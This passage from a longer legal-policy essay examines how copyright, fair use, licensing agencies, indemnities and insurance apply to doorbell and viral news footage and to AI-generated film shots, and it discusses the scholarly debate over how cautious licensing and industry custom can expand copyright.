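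Morel was a professional, and professionals bring most of these cases. LoMonte and Reed cite a study of 1,157 copyright suits over twelve months, in which professionals filed 907 and amateurs only 16. A householder is unlikely to sue, since she has probably never registered a copyright. But if she sells the clip to an agency, the newsroom has to deal with a company that knows how to register works and send demands.

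Sharing footage within a broadcasting group exposes more outlets to copyright claims. In *Nicklen v. Sinclair Broadcast Group* (2021), Paul Nicklen sued over his video of a starving polar bear, which Sinclair and its affiliates had embedded in online articles without a licence. Judge Jed Rakoff refused to dismiss the case. The risk is greater for a news agency, which distributes footage to even more outlets. Global Weather Productions, which owns storm footage, sued Reuters over pictures of a blizzard in Buffalo and sought $7.65 million, based on 1,275 Reuters customers. Reuters had to fight the claim, but in September 2025 the judge ruled that no jury could rationally award that sum on the evidence and said Global Weather Productions was "looking for a windfall", according to RBR's *Stormchaser Suits Drag Radio, TV Companies To Court*.

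Newsrooms also post their bulletins on YouTube, where an agency can use Content ID or request removal without first going to court. A licence avoids this only if it covers YouTube, and SWNS's standard terms require separate consent for posting there.

### Using the clip without permission

In the United States, a newsroom that copies a copyrighted clip can claim fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the new use, the nature of the original, how much of it the newsroom used, and the effect on the market for it. News reporting helps with the first factor but doesn't decide the case.

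A newsroom's fair use argument is strongest when the story is about the video itself. In 2016 a man used Facebook to stream 45 minutes of live video of his partner giving birth. ABC showed part of it while discussing why people broadcast such private moments, and a federal judge in New York ruled that this was fair use. LoMonte and Reed think the same reasoning would protect a report about a cat that had learned to ring its owner's doorbell.

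They go further and suggest that almost any news use of security footage serves a new purpose, because the camera was there to protect the house. That seems too generous. A householder who posts a clip of the cat on TikTok to amuse people is already using it for the same purpose as a light news item, and this is even clearer when an agency offers the clip to broadcasters.

Newsrooms have a weaker fair use defence when they use a video simply to show an event. A court found no fair use when a media company published the amateur photograph of police arresting a terrorism suspect in New York, because the picture was only "an illustrative aid". LoMonte and Reed also mention a Tennessee station that illustrated the weather with doorbell footage of a truck sliding on ice. If that footage had a copyright, the station's case would be closer to that of the photograph than to that of the birth video.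 Debevoise's *Copyright's Big Year* (2026) similarly concludes from recent rulings, including one against the publisher of *The Independent*, that a publisher has to engage with the original work and that adding context is not enough.

A federal appeals court took the same approach in April 2026 in *Richardson v. Townsquare Media*. Delray Richardson had filmed the basketball player Michael Jordan breaking up a fight. Townsquare's hip-hop site, XXL, embedded the whole 42-second video in an article, and a lower court dismissed Richardson's claim on the ground of fair use. The appeals court revived the claim, finding it debatable whether the article commented on the video or merely used it to show the fight. *We Still Don’t Know the Second Circuit’s Position on Embedding*, on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the judges left that question open because of the other fair use factors. They gave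 little weight to the advertising beside the article, since newspapers and television stations also carry advertising. They were more troubled that the article might have given readers a substitute for a video they would otherwise have had to pay for, as Mealey's *2nd Circuit* (2026) reports.

Embedding did help Townsquare with a second video, a YouTube interview, because the court held that YouTube's terms allowed the site to embed it. But the court declined to adopt a rule, followed in California, that a website doesn't display a video hosted on someone else's server, according to Proskauer's *Second Circuit Sidesteps Server Test in Embedded Video Copyright Ruling* (2026). A New York newsroom therefore needs the platform's terms to cover the embed. It's doubtful that those terms help when a stranger uploaded the video, because he can't grant rights he doesn't have.

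The second factor should favour newsrooms that use doorbell footage, because the footage is factual and involves little creativity. The third weighs against them if they show the whole clip, as they often will when it lasts only ten seconds. The fourth is the most uncertain. LoMonte and Reed see no conspicuous evidence that people widely buy and sell licences for doorbell footage, and conclude that a householder would struggle to prove a loss. Yet ViralPress publishes a rule on who owns security-camera video, which suggests that some of it is sold, and since 2022 Amazon has had a syndicated television show built on Ring clips.

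LoMonte and Reed accept that the fair use analysis could change if media companies started paying for such footage. Each licence a newsroom buys to avoid a dispute is then a small piece of evidence against later newsrooms that rely on fair use.

British law has a narrower exception for reporting current events, and the use must be fair. It covers films but not photographs, so a newsroom can rely on it for a doorbell video but not for a phone photo. Vioque (2025), in *Channel 5 Defends Hurricane Footage As Fair Reporting*, describes the broadcaster trying to rely on the exception against a storm chaser whose footage of Hurricane Beryl it had shown in a news programme. The exception matters more to British newsrooms than fair use does to American ones, because copyright probably protects doorbell footage in Britain.

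### Jukin Media and the comedy show

The court case that deals most fully with viral clips concerns a comedy series. Equals Three, the company of YouTube comedian Ray William Johnson, made short programmes in which a host showed viral videos and joked about them. At least 18 episodes used videos that Jukin Media controlled. After Jukin sent a letter alleging infringement, Equals Three sued for a declaration that its episodes were lawful.

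In October 2015 a federal judge in California reviewed each episode and found that 17 of the 18 uses favoured fair use. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Fair Use, Viral Videos, and Correcting the Record About the Jukin Case* (2016) explains the reasoning. The judge considered these 17 uses "highly transformative" because the host's jokes, voice-over and editing were about the clips. That finding shaped the rest of the analysis. He gave the creative nature of the originals only slight weight and allowed the show to take even the best moment of a clip, as long as it took no more than it reasonably needed. He treated the market factor as neutral because the evidence of harm was hypothetical.

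Equals Three won on 17 clips and lost on one, which showed the first person to buy an iPhone 6 in Perth, Australia, dropping it in front of a television crew. The jokes in that episode weren't aimed at the clip, so showing it served much the same purpose as the original footage, which was to let people see what had happened. Many news bulletins use viral video this way, so the loss is a better guide for newsrooms than the 17 wins.

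Even so, Equals Three didn't get a judgment for the 17, because only Jukin had asked the judge to decide the issue without a trial. The case went to a jury, and the companies settled in March 2016 before a verdict. An anonymous juror then told The Hollywood Reporter that the jury would have sided with Jukin. Tubefilter's *Ray William Johnson’s Equals Three, Jukin Media Reach Settlement* (2016) therefore presented the settlement as a narrow escape for Johnson. Davis Wright Tremaine replies that the remark has no legal force and that only the judge's opinion has lasting effect. The firm is right about precedent, but a publisher deciding whether to risk a trial would reasonably want to know how a jury reacted.

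The ruling also predates *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court made it harder to establish fair use just by showing that a new work has a new meaning. Jokes about the clip itself should still count as a good reason for copying it. The judge's relaxed view of harm to the market looks more vulnerable to challenge, since selling licences for viral clips is now an established business.

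### Can an agency sue?

An agency that demands payment for a clip may have no right to sue over it. Viral DRM, which syndicates storm chasers' videos, had 45 active US cases in December 2024, according to Ritti (2024). One accused Seven West Media, the company behind Australia's 7News, of downloading storm videos from YouTube, removing the ownership details and reusing the footage in its own uploads.

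To sue for infringement in the United States, Viral DRM had to be a copyright owner or an exclusive licensee. In *Viral DRM LLC v. Seven West Media Limited*, the federal court in San Francisco held in February 2025 that the company's contract made it neither. The contract gave it "exclusive agency rights" to manage the videographers' work, including registering copyrights and pursuing infringers, but managing and enforcing a copyright isn't one of the exclusive rights under copyright law. The videographers kept all ownership and could still license their videos to others if they told Viral DRM. The company's own permission to show and distribute the videos was non-exclusive.

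The judge contrasted this with an earlier case in which the photo agency Minden could sue because its photographers had promised that no other agent would license their pictures. An agency's right to sue can therefore depend on whether the person who took the footage may still license it through somebody else. That could be a problem for an agency if the householder has already shared the clip through Ring.

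In *Viral DRM, LLC v. Anton Shubstorsky*, another judge of the same court refused Viral DRM a default judgment, which a court can give when the defendant doesn't respond, and dismissed the case because the company had no right to sue. Courts can easily miss this problem when nobody appears for the defence. *Serial Copyright Plaintiff Lacks Standing to Enforce Third-Party Copyrights*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that judges rarely ask unprompted to see the underlying contract.

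Viral DRM did better in Texas, where it had acquired the video itself along with the right to sue over past copying. The defendant, a Chevrolet dealership, had added sound and captions and posted the video as its own promotion. Finnegan reports that the court let Viral DRM sue and rejected fair use because the altered video replaced the one Viral DRM was selling. Global Weather Productions also relies on assignments, according to Ritti's *Content creator agrees to drop US copyright claim against DiCaprio* (2025). A newsroom that receives a demand should therefore ask to see the contract. However, an agency with a bad contract can rewrite it, and the person who filmed the clip can still sue instead.

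An agency that can't sue for infringement may still have another claim. US law forbids people to remove copyright information, such as a watermark, knowing that this will help infringement, and anyone injured by the removal may sue. The court let Viral DRM pursue that claim against Seven West, so a newsroom that crops out an agency's logo takes a separate legal risk. Copying a YouTube video with downloading software carries another risk. Slashdot reports that in February 2026 a magistrate judge in California let a claim go ahead on the theory that such copying bypasses a technical lock.

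None of these claims works well for a doorbell clip with no author. Removing a watermark can't aid infringement if there is no copyright to infringe, and the rule on technical locks covers only works that copyright protects. The storm chasers avoid this problem because they choose where to point the camera and when to record. Their cases show how agencies and newsrooms fight over short clips, but not how a court would treat the clip of the van in the pond.

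### Who gains, and who carries the risk

Large news organisations get most of the benefit. They can buy from agencies on standard terms, have lawyers assess demand letters, and spread the cost of a clip over many stations. They also sell footage. News Corp, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, bought the video agency Storyful in 2013. If the permission is broad enough, a broadcaster that gets a doorbell clip free from a household can sell a report containing it to other stations, few of which will ask whether anyone owns the clip.

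Smaller outlets face the same claims as large ones but are less able to absorb the losses that an agency's contract leaves with the buyer. Global Weather Productions had filed 114 suits by March 2026, according to RBR, and the defendants included Reuters, the station owners Nexstar and TEGNA, and much smaller companies. The list of defendants doesn't prove that small outlets are sued more often.

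A small station may also have kept poor records of permission. In May 2026 a federal court in Arkansas refused to decide a claim against the radio station La Zeta 95.7 without a trial. The station had used a man's video of tornado damage, and according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026), the two sides still disputed whether it had permission and whether its use was fair. A screenshot of a clear "yes" from him might have spared the station the dispute over permission.

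Freelancers are on both sides of these disputes. Richardson and the storm chasers are independent videographers trying to stop companies from using their work without paying. A group of storm chasers sued Meta in January 2026 over repeated copying on its platforms, according to TorrentFreak's *Storm Chasers Sue Meta for Ignoring Repeat Infringements of Popular Accounts* (2026). But a freelancer who sells footage that includes someone else's clip may have to give the same kind of warranty and indemnity as a householder.

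Freelance videographers compete with automatic footage, such as doorbell video. LoMonte and Reed argue that if newsrooms use this footage instead of buying from videographers, that is a reason to deny it copyright, because the law should encourage human work. But denying copyright could easily hurt freelancers, because it makes the footage cheaper and gives newsrooms another reason to use it instead of sending anyone.

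## What does the practice change for studios and streamers?

Streaming services charge people for films and programmes they can't watch elsewhere. Netflix wrote in its *Annual Report 10-K* (2026) that "original and exclusive programming can help differentiate our service". A newsroom that needs a doorbell clip for one bulletin can accept that nobody may own it. A studio expects to earn money from a film for decades, through foreign sales, sequels and toys, and it needs copyright to stop companies that have never signed a contract with it from copying it.

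Suppose a streamer makes a drama about the siege of a harbour town and uses a video model for some of the shots.

### What a rival could reuse

When an effects company generates a harbour at dawn from a text prompt and puts it behind actors filmed against a green screen, that background, which film-makers call a plate, has no copyright in the United States. But a rival has only the finished shot to copy from. It would have to cut out the actors and fill the holes, so generating its own harbour would be easier. If a series opens on the empty harbour, though, anyone could copy that shot as it stands.

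Adding generated people to a filmed crowd is usually safer. If the crew films 40 extras on the quay and an AI model adds 4,000 more people, the streamer still owns the footage of the 40, so copying the whole shot infringes its copyright. Similarly, when software makes a filmed actor look younger, the actor's performance stays protected, and the actor can also object to some uses of their face.

A sequence without actors has less protection. If a model generates a two-minute sea battle shot by shot, the streamer probably owns the order of the shots and any sound its staff made, but a rival documentary maker could use any single shot of burning ships. Studios now generate this kind of material. Gerut (2026) reports in *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* that Netflix's production teams have used AI to enhance crowd scenes, opening shots and historical battles.

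The streamer would lose most if the element without clear copyright protection were a character. Suppose the townspeople fear a sea monster whose look came entirely from prompts. Copyright in the script may protect the monster's history and habits, and a trademark may protect its name on toys, but neither would clearly stop another company from selling an identical-looking toy under a different name. The monster would also appear in every sequel and game, so the decision to generate its look from prompts would weaken the streamer's rights in all of them.

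### Chain of title without an author

Before buying or distributing a film, a company checks its chain of title, the documents showing that the producer holds every right needed to exploit it. For the siege drama, these would include contracts in which the screenwriter, the director, the composer and the effects company pass their rights to the producer. A shot made from a prompt has no author, so the effects company has no copyright in the harbour shot to pass on, even if its contract assigns all its rights.

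An AI tool's terms can also bring in an owner the producer didn't expect. Udio doesn't give users the rights in its output, so a song made with it would leave a gap in the chain of title even if no court would recognise a copyright in the song.

Lawyers deal with this by asking how people made each part of the film. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Who Owns Creativity?* (2025) advises buyers to find out which AI tools the seller used, how much people controlled the results, and what terms the tools' contracts contain. It also advises having the seller warrant that it has disclosed all its AI use. It recommends that, during production, filmmakers log their AI use, save versions that show what people contributed, and tag files that contain generated material.

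These records can help both sides in a lawsuit. A log showing that an artist repainted the burning ships supports the streamer's claim to them, but the same log may show that nobody altered the harbour. American courts generally let each side demand relevant documents from the other. A streamer that sued over the battle might therefore have to give the defendant a list of the shots that anyone was free to copy, though it would still be better off than a streamer with no records.

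Troutman Pepper Locke also suggests a warranty that AI did not substantially generate the work. A promise that nobody used AI at all would be much harder to prove. Editing programs already use it for routine jobs such as removing objects and steadying shaky footage, so an editor may not think to mention it. Camera originals, layered project files and successive drafts are good evidence of how people made particular shots, but they cannot prove that a subcontractor's freelancer never generated anything. Embedded metadata can show that a model made a file, but missing metadata proves little because people can remove it or lose it when exporting the file. A producer would do better to promise something narrower that it can check, such as that people designed every main character.

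### What Netflix and the guilds require

Netflix issued guidance on generative AI to its production partners in August 2025, which Kidscreen's *Netflix releases guidelines for using generative AI in content production* (2025) summarises. Partners must tell Netflix about any use they intend. A conversation may be enough if the use meets five conditions:

- The output doesn't copy other people's protected material.
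- The tool doesn't store production data or train on it.
- The work takes place in a secure system where possible.
- The generated material is "temporary and not part of the final deliverables".
- AI doesn't replace performances or union work without consent.

If the use fails any of these, the partner must ask Netflix for guidance and may need written approval. TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* reports that written approval is required for final deliverables, performers' likenesses, personal data and other people's intellectual property. Partners also need it to generate main characters, key visual elements or settings that are central to the story. Netflix gives the example of a second killer doll for its Korean drama *Squid Game*.

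Most of these rules protect other people's rights, but the rule on characters and settings also protects Netflix's ownership of the elements a rival would most like to copy. Under that rule, the streamer in the siege example would have had to approve the sea monster before anyone generated it.

Mark Lezama, a copyright litigator, points out in Knobbe Martens' *Mark Lezama Discusses Netflix’s AI Content Policy with World Trademark Review* that the rules depend on suppliers reporting their own AI use. Netflix applies the same principles to suppliers that combine several AI tools into their own process, but an effects company can report only what its staff and freelancers tell it.

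Under the agreement that ended the 2023 Writers Guild of America (WGA) strike, writers need the studio's consent to use generative AI, and the studio may refuse a use that "could adversely affect the copyrightability or exploitation of the work". *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers' Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reproduces the full clause. The clause's purpose is clear, according to RightsTech's *When AI Writes On Spec* (2023), because studios usually keep the copyright in the scripts they commission. It remains in force under the agreement that the WGA (2026) reached with the studios in April, which lasts until 1 May 2030. That agreement changed only one other paragraph of the AI article, which now requires studios to notify the guild if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system.

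If a writer uses generated dialogue with the studio's consent, the guild counts the whole script as the writer's work for pay and credit, but the studio may still have no copyright in the generated lines. A studio that gives a writer a generated screenplay must disclose where it came from and pay at least the minimum for an original screenplay, not the lower fee for a rewrite. Starting with a generated script therefore saves little on the writer's fee and weakens the studio's copyright.

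Actors have restricted synthetic performers, which are AI-created characters not copied from a particular actor. In their 2026 agreement with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, producers state that they don't intend to use one in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects each case to take about a month of negotiation and possibly arbitration (TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*). Members ratified the deal with 91.4% in favour, Screen Daily reports. The union wants to protect its members' jobs, but the rule also discourages studios from casting leads whose appearance they might not own.

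The Directors Guild of America's 2026 agreement strengthens directors' creative authority over AI-generated footage, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis. That could help a studio's copyright claim if the director's decisions are visible on screen.

### Who pays when something goes wrong

AI companies offer some customers an indemnity, but the terms vary widely. When Getty Images launched an image generator in 2023, it promised business customers uncapped indemnity. Its cheaper service, iStock, launched a similar tool in 2024 with legal cover of up to $10,000 per image. Midjourney's terms offered users no indemnity and let the company recover its costs from a user who knowingly infringed.

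The exclusions in AI companies' indemnities matter as much as the caps. As of 2025, OpenAI's indemnity for business users didn't apply if the customer knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe, ignored the safety filters, or had no right to use its input. It also excluded output that the customer had modified or combined with other companies' products. Google's indemnity covered only unmodified output. Both companies excluded trademark claims arising from commercial use of the output.

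Under American law, a studio gains rights in a generated shot by having people change it, but the more they change it, the weaker the studio's claim on an indemnity that excludes modified output. Nearly every effects shot also goes through other software before it reaches the screen. A studio should therefore ask for an indemnity that still applies after ordinary editing, which a large customer may be able to negotiate.

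None of these indemnities gives the streamer ownership of a shot or compensates it when a rival copies one. For contracts with effects companies, Troutman Pepper Locke suggests a broader indemnity that also applies if a work "cannot be registered or enforced due to authorship issues". The streamer could then claim money from the effects company, though a small company could hardly pay what a successful monster character is worth.

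Distributors usually won't accept a film without errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims such as infringement and defamation. They commonly require $1 million of cover per claim and $3 million in total. The insurer normally expects the producer to have checked the chain of title, so records of AI use matter for insurance too.

Some insurers have begun to exclude claims involving AI. In 2025, W. R. Berkley introduced what it calls an "absolute" exclusion for three types of business policy, including errors and omissions. It bars claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the use of AI, according to The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026). Courts read "arising out of" broadly. If the siege drama's policy contained this wording and a photographer claimed that the generated harbour copied her picture,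 the insurer would have good grounds to refuse payment. It might also contest a claim about a ship that an artist had painted by hand into the same shot.

A separate exclusion applies to general liability insurance, which covers accidents and some claims over advertising. Haynes Boone's *What Every Lawyer Should Know* explains that in January 2026 the organisation that writes standard wording for American insurers issued an endorsement removing cover for injury or damage arising from generative AI. The endorsement is optional, but insurers rely heavily on these forms, according to Jones Day's *Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026). This exclusion probably matters less to studios, because general liability policies usually leave out most copyright claims against media companies.

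It isn't clear how common either exclusion will become. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that insurers were still deciding in July 2026 and that customers could influence the outcome when they negotiated renewals. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers at Slaughter and May, write that some insurers are considering more targeted cover instead. The law firm Fenwick warns that a policy may exclude AI without mentioning it, through its definitions or the answers on the application form. A producer who forgets to mention the generated harbour on the form could have trouble later.

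This evidence is about business insurance in general. No insurer appears to have announced refusing a film, or charging more for one, because of generated shots.

| What happens | AI company's indemnity | Errors and omissions insurance | Effects company's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photographer claims that the harbour copies her picture | May pay, unless an exclusion applies | Usually pays, unless the policy excludes AI | Pays if the effects company promised to and can afford it |
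| A rival reuses the harbour | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Pays only if the contract covers missing copyright |
| A distributor rejects the series because the effects company hid its use of AI | Pays nothing | Usually pays nothing | Pays if the effects company promised full disclosure and can afford it |

### Scoring a shot for risk

Studios can also buy software that checks for copying before release. CopySight, a startup, scans images and video for faces, logos and other people's intellectual property and gives each file a "Copy Score". *Can an AI Copyright Risk Detector Protect Artists and Studios?* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the company hopes the score will become an industry standard, like a credit score. To test the software, Cheng used Google's Gemini to make a space knight that closely resembled the Mandalorian, a *Star Wars* character.

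A tool like this could catch a problem before a producer gets a lawyer's letter about it. Akin's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA* notes that under the writers' agreement, a studio can't require writers to use a program that writes, but it can require them to use one that checks for plagiarism or infringement.

But the score measures the risk of infringing other people's rights, not whether the studio has any of its own. The sea monster might get a perfect score because it resembles nothing else, and still have no owner. A buyer who accepted a good score in place of records of human work would have checked the risk of infringement but not ownership. The score can't settle an infringement claim either, since a court would compare the two works itself and ask whether the film-makers, or the model they used, had copied.

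### What companies have disclosed

Netflix warns investors in its January 2026 filing that copyright protection for AI-generated material "is uncertain". TVBEurope reports that Netflix gave the same warning in an earlier filing. Disney's *2025 Annual Report* contains nearly the same words about intellectual property generated by new technologies. Netflix also warns that it may not be indemnified or insured against claims over its content, and Disney says its insurance may not cover every loss.

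Companies write these passages partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so they list things that might go wrong whether or not anything has. Neither company gives a figure with its warning. The passages still show that lawyers at two of the largest buyers of film and television consider the question open.

Better evidence of an effect on studios comes from a film that left generated footage out. In August 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported on Disney's plan to put an AI copy of Dwayne Johnson's face on a body double for a few shots of its live-action *Moana*. Johnson had agreed, and Disney negotiated with an AI company for 18 months, but none of the footage was to appear in the finished film. According to people involved, Disney's lawyers worried that the studio might not own every element of the film. They also worried about data security, so copyright uncertainty may not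 have been the deciding reason. The ownership concern is surprising because most of each shot would have been ordinary filmed footage.

Netflix has reported savings from using AI. Ted Sarandos, its co-chief executive, said in July 2026 that the documentary series *The American Experiment* contained 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage that the company had produced "twice as fast and at half the cost". A year earlier he told investors that an AI-assisted team had finished a building collapse in the Argentine series *El Eternauta* ten times faster than it could have with conventional effects. Gerut reports that productions had used generative AI in 300 Netflix titles by mid-July 2026, mostly after filming.

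The company is describing its own projects, and Gerut gives no budget for the 17 minutes. "AI-enhanced" also covers footage that a crew filmed and software improved, much of which would keep its copyright. Even so, the company expected to spend up to $20 billion on programmes in 2026 and evidently thinks the savings are worth some uncertainty about ownership. It has an incentive to generate the shots that are expensive to film and carry little of the story, and not owning those shots would also harm it least.

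### Is copyright in the whole film enough?

A studio executive could reply that the exposure hardly matters, because the siege drama as a whole has a copyright, like the lighthouse film, and the main threat has always been piracy of whole films and episodes. The generated part may also be small, since 17 minutes would be less than 6% of a series of five one-hour episodes.

Rivals also have less reason to copy a generated shot than a filmed one, because a model that can make a harbour for the streamer can make one for them, with the ships where they want them. On YouTube, the streamer could probably keep control even of shots it doesn't own, because Content ID would match a stranger's upload of the burning ships unless the streamer had excluded that footage from its reference file, which it should do.

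This reply is right about most effects shots, but not about anything valuable because people recognise it. A rival would want the sea monster because viewers already knew it, so generating a different monster would not help. Disney has some experience of losing copyright in a character, and tells investors that it expects revenue from properties such as *Steamboat Willie* to fall "to some extent" as copyrights end. It still has later versions of Mickey Mouse and its trademarks to rely on. A monster with no copyright from the start would not have decades of protected sales behind it or protected older versions to fall back on.

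Copyright protection for a film also narrows as the share of generated material grows. A film with a human script, filmed actors and a few generated backgrounds has broad protection. One made entirely from prompted shots, without actors, has so little that an editor could probably take a minute of it, rearrange the shots and add new sound without infringing. A buyer paying for exclusive rights would get much less from the second film, even if both had a valid registration.

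Studios can cheaply avoid the worst of these problems by having an artist draw their characters. A drawing of the sea monster, like the lighthouse director's drawing of her keeper, would give the streamer a copyright to enforce against the company selling the toy.

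## Does licensing make the law more certain or less?

Licensing gives the companies that sign a deal more certainty, but it doesn't clarify the law for anyone else and can mislead them. When a London broadcaster licenses the Ohio doorbell clip of the van rolling into a pond, it learns what it must pay, where it may show the clip and whom to claim against if something goes wrong. A rival channel learns only that somebody paid, and may conclude that the clip has an owner, although the broadcaster may have paid because it didn't know whether the clip had one.

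American scholars have argued about the effects of licensing since the 1990s, mostly over songs, photographs and film clips that were certainly copyrighted. They disagreed about how far an owner's rights reach. With footage from an automatic camera or an AI model, it is also unclear whether there is an owner, so their arguments apply only in part.

### The case for leaving it to contracts

In *Contracting into liability rules*, the American law professor Robert Merges (1996) opposed compulsory licences, which let anyone use a work at a price the law sets. When an owner can refuse permission, anyone who wants to use the work has to find the owner and agree a price, which is expensive for a single deal. But companies that need permission repeatedly have a reason to share the cost of a standing system. Songwriters and music publishers formed ASCAP, which licenses its members' songs to radio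 stations and bars, and car and aircraft makers pooled their patents. These bodies write their own rules for valuing members' rights. Merges concluded that Congress didn't need to impose a licence on the multimedia industry, because its companies would build similar systems themselves.

According to *Contracting Around Liability Rules* (2012), one article convinced many scholars that owners should be able to refuse permission, because owners bargain that power away when a deal suits them. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Essential Economics of Collective Copyright Management in the Twenty-First Century* (2025) argues that reliable standard terms lower the average cost of a deal, so more people can take part and more kinds of works become available.

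Luminate considers contracts more definite than the legal status of AI output, quicker to act on and easier to apply across borders. Licensing footage whose copyright is uncertain has some of these advantages. An agency's standard terms let a newsroom license a clip the same day, while no court seems to have ruled on whether a doorbell clip has copyright. One worldwide licence covers the van clip in New York, where it probably has no copyright, and in London, where it probably does. Contracts also change quickly. Udio rewrote its ownership terms within months of settling with record labels, whereas LoMonte and Reed note that Congress last overhauled the Copyright Act in 1976.

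But the systems Merges described grew out of strong property rights. ASCAP can make a bar pay because playing its members' songs without permission is infringement. In the United States, an agency selling the van clip has no infringement claim against someone who copied it from the news.

Companies do bargain from weaker positions. García (2013), in *Private Copyright Reform*, found that licensors and licensees agreed their own terms in place of a compulsory licence, which was more efficient for them but raised concerns about fairness to others. Under a compulsory licence, however, a user who refuses to negotiate still owes the price the law sets, while a person who copies footage with no author owes nothing. The closest equivalent to ASCAP for such footage is Content ID, which gets its power from YouTube's control over its own site.

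### How a cautious licence becomes evidence

In *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law*, Gibson (2007) argued that licensing can expand copyright even if no judge or legislator wants it to. James Gibson, also a law professor, called the process "doctrinal feedback". It works like this:

1. A film-maker wants to use a small part of someone else's work. Her lawyer gives her an 80% chance of winning on fair use, and nobody usually sells licences for this kind of use.
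2. Losing could stop the film and cost far more than a licence. Her insurer and distributor don't want a lawsuit even if she would win it, so she pays.
3. Other film-makers do the same, and within a few years there is a regular market in such licences.
4. Judges deciding on fair use ask whether the copying harms the owner's market. Because a market now exists, the next film-maker's chance of winning might be only 20%.
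5. Uses that once seemed completely safe now look doubtful, so people start buying licences for those too.

The pressure in the second step can be severe. Gibson mentions a documentary that reportedly cost $218 to make but needed another $230,000, mostly for permissions, before a distributor would take it.

The fourth step depends heavily on *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1994 decision by a federal appeals court in New York. Scientists at the oil company Texaco photocopied journal articles for their own files. The two sides agreed to focus on one scientist, who had copied eight articles from a chemistry journal. Publishers could already sell permission to photocopy through the Copyright Clearance Center, a licensing organisation. Two of the three judges counted the unpaid fees as harm to the publishers and rejected Texaco's fair use defence.

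That reasoning is circular. The publishers lost a licence fee only if Texaco's copying was not fair use, so counting the fee as a loss assumes the answer to the question the court had to decide. Judge Jacobs pointed out in his dissent that the court was rejecting Texaco's defence because of a market that would not take shape unless courts rejected that defence.

The majority tried to avoid circular reasoning by counting only markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". This excludes hypothetical fees but gives more weight to licences people actually bought, including those bought out of caution. The Supreme Court never considered the reasoning, because Texaco settled while its request for a hearing was pending.

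Two years later, a copy shop in Michigan lost a case over the packs of readings it sold to students. Its competitors were already paying the publishers, which helped defeat its fair use claim.

In *Rights Accretion Redux*, Gibson (2020) identified two main mistakes in his own theory. He had overstated the role of risk aversion, since the cost of a lawsuit is enough to make even someone who isn't risk-averse pay for a license. He had also assumed that users could never act together, but in 2005 documentary filmmakers published a statement of what they considered fair use and persuaded insurers to accept it. Journalists and others later produced similar codes.

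Courts can also stop licensing from narrowing fair use. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), the same appeals court let a publisher print small images of Grateful Dead concert posters in an illustrated history of the band. It held that a copyright owner can't prevent transformative uses just by selling licences for them.

Some scholars reply that fair use is more predictable than Gibson assumes, but he is unconvinced. One study found an 87% success rate, but only for individuals who had copied part of a work for a transformative purpose. Gibson also admits that he tells clients to buy a licence even when he is fairly confident that they would win in court. This is one lawyer's account, but it is revealing because he knows that his advice contributes to the process he criticises.

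Foreign law could also affect how American law treats the van clip. Gibson noted that American licensing practice may reflect stricter laws abroad. If a network buys a worldwide licence because it needs one for London, an agency could later cite that sale in a New York case as evidence of a market.

He thinks judges should give little weight to cheap licences, as they often do in patent cases. In 1924 the Supreme Court did this with a licence for a tyre-making machine that cost less than 1% of the machine's price, reasoning that a small manufacturer had sensibly paid to avoid a lawsuit. A $100 payment for a doorbell clip looks much the same. A newsroom could say in the contract that it doesn't accept that it needed permission. Licensees have had some success with such clauses in patent cases.

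### When custom stands in for law

Jennifer Rothman, another law professor, objects more broadly that courts shouldn't treat an industry's habits as a guide to anyone's rights. In *The Questionable Use of Custom in Intellectual Property* (2007), she writes that large media companies seek permission for nearly everything, even material the law doesn't protect. When Don DeLillo wanted to call a novel *Panasonic*, his publisher asked the electronics company for permission. The company refused, and the publisher made him change the title, although in Rothman's view trademark law didn't prevent him from using the original one.

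Licensing habits can influence judges. In *Ringgold v. Black Entertainment Television* (1997), a poster of Faith Ringgold's art appeared in the background of a sitcom for under thirty seconds. The trial judge found fair use without considering industry practice. The appeals court overturned that ruling, partly because television producers customarily paid for art used as set decoration.

Rothman rejects the usual reasons for trusting custom. Media companies mostly seek permission to avoid lawsuits and stay on good terms with one another, so their customs are not necessarily good rules. People expect to need a licence because they have seen others buy one, so their expectations are a poor reason for the law to follow the custom. Following custom also doesn't respect people's freedom to make their own arrangements, because it binds outsiders who had no part in creating the custom.

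Custom also favours the side with more money. Tushnet (2006), in *IP Scholars conference, third parallel session*, notes Rothman's point that large companies find it easier to prove their version of a custom in court. Rothman found that judges often hold breaking with custom against people but rarely accept following it as a defence. She is wary even of the film-makers' statement of best practices, because a court might treat it as the limit of what is fair.

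Richard Epstein has defended the use of custom in many contract and accident disputes. In reply to Rothman, Epstein (2007) accepted some points but distinguished useful customs from dubious ones. Rothman (2007) answered in *Why Custom Cannot Save Copyright's Fair Use Defense* that custom has some relevance but limited value in intellectual property.

There is room for agreement on news footage. If a householder answers "yes" to a producer's message, newsroom custom can help a court decide what she agreed to, and Rothman accepts that use of custom. But custom can't show that she is the clip's author. Neither can the viral-video agencies' rule that whoever bought a security system owns its footage. The agencies wrote that rule to make clips easier to sell, and people who copy clips had no say in it.

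### False claims to free material

*Copyfraud* (Mazzone, 2006) examines claims to copyright in works that plainly have none. For example, one pocket edition of the US Constitution carries a notice forbidding anyone to reproduce any part of it without the publisher's permission.

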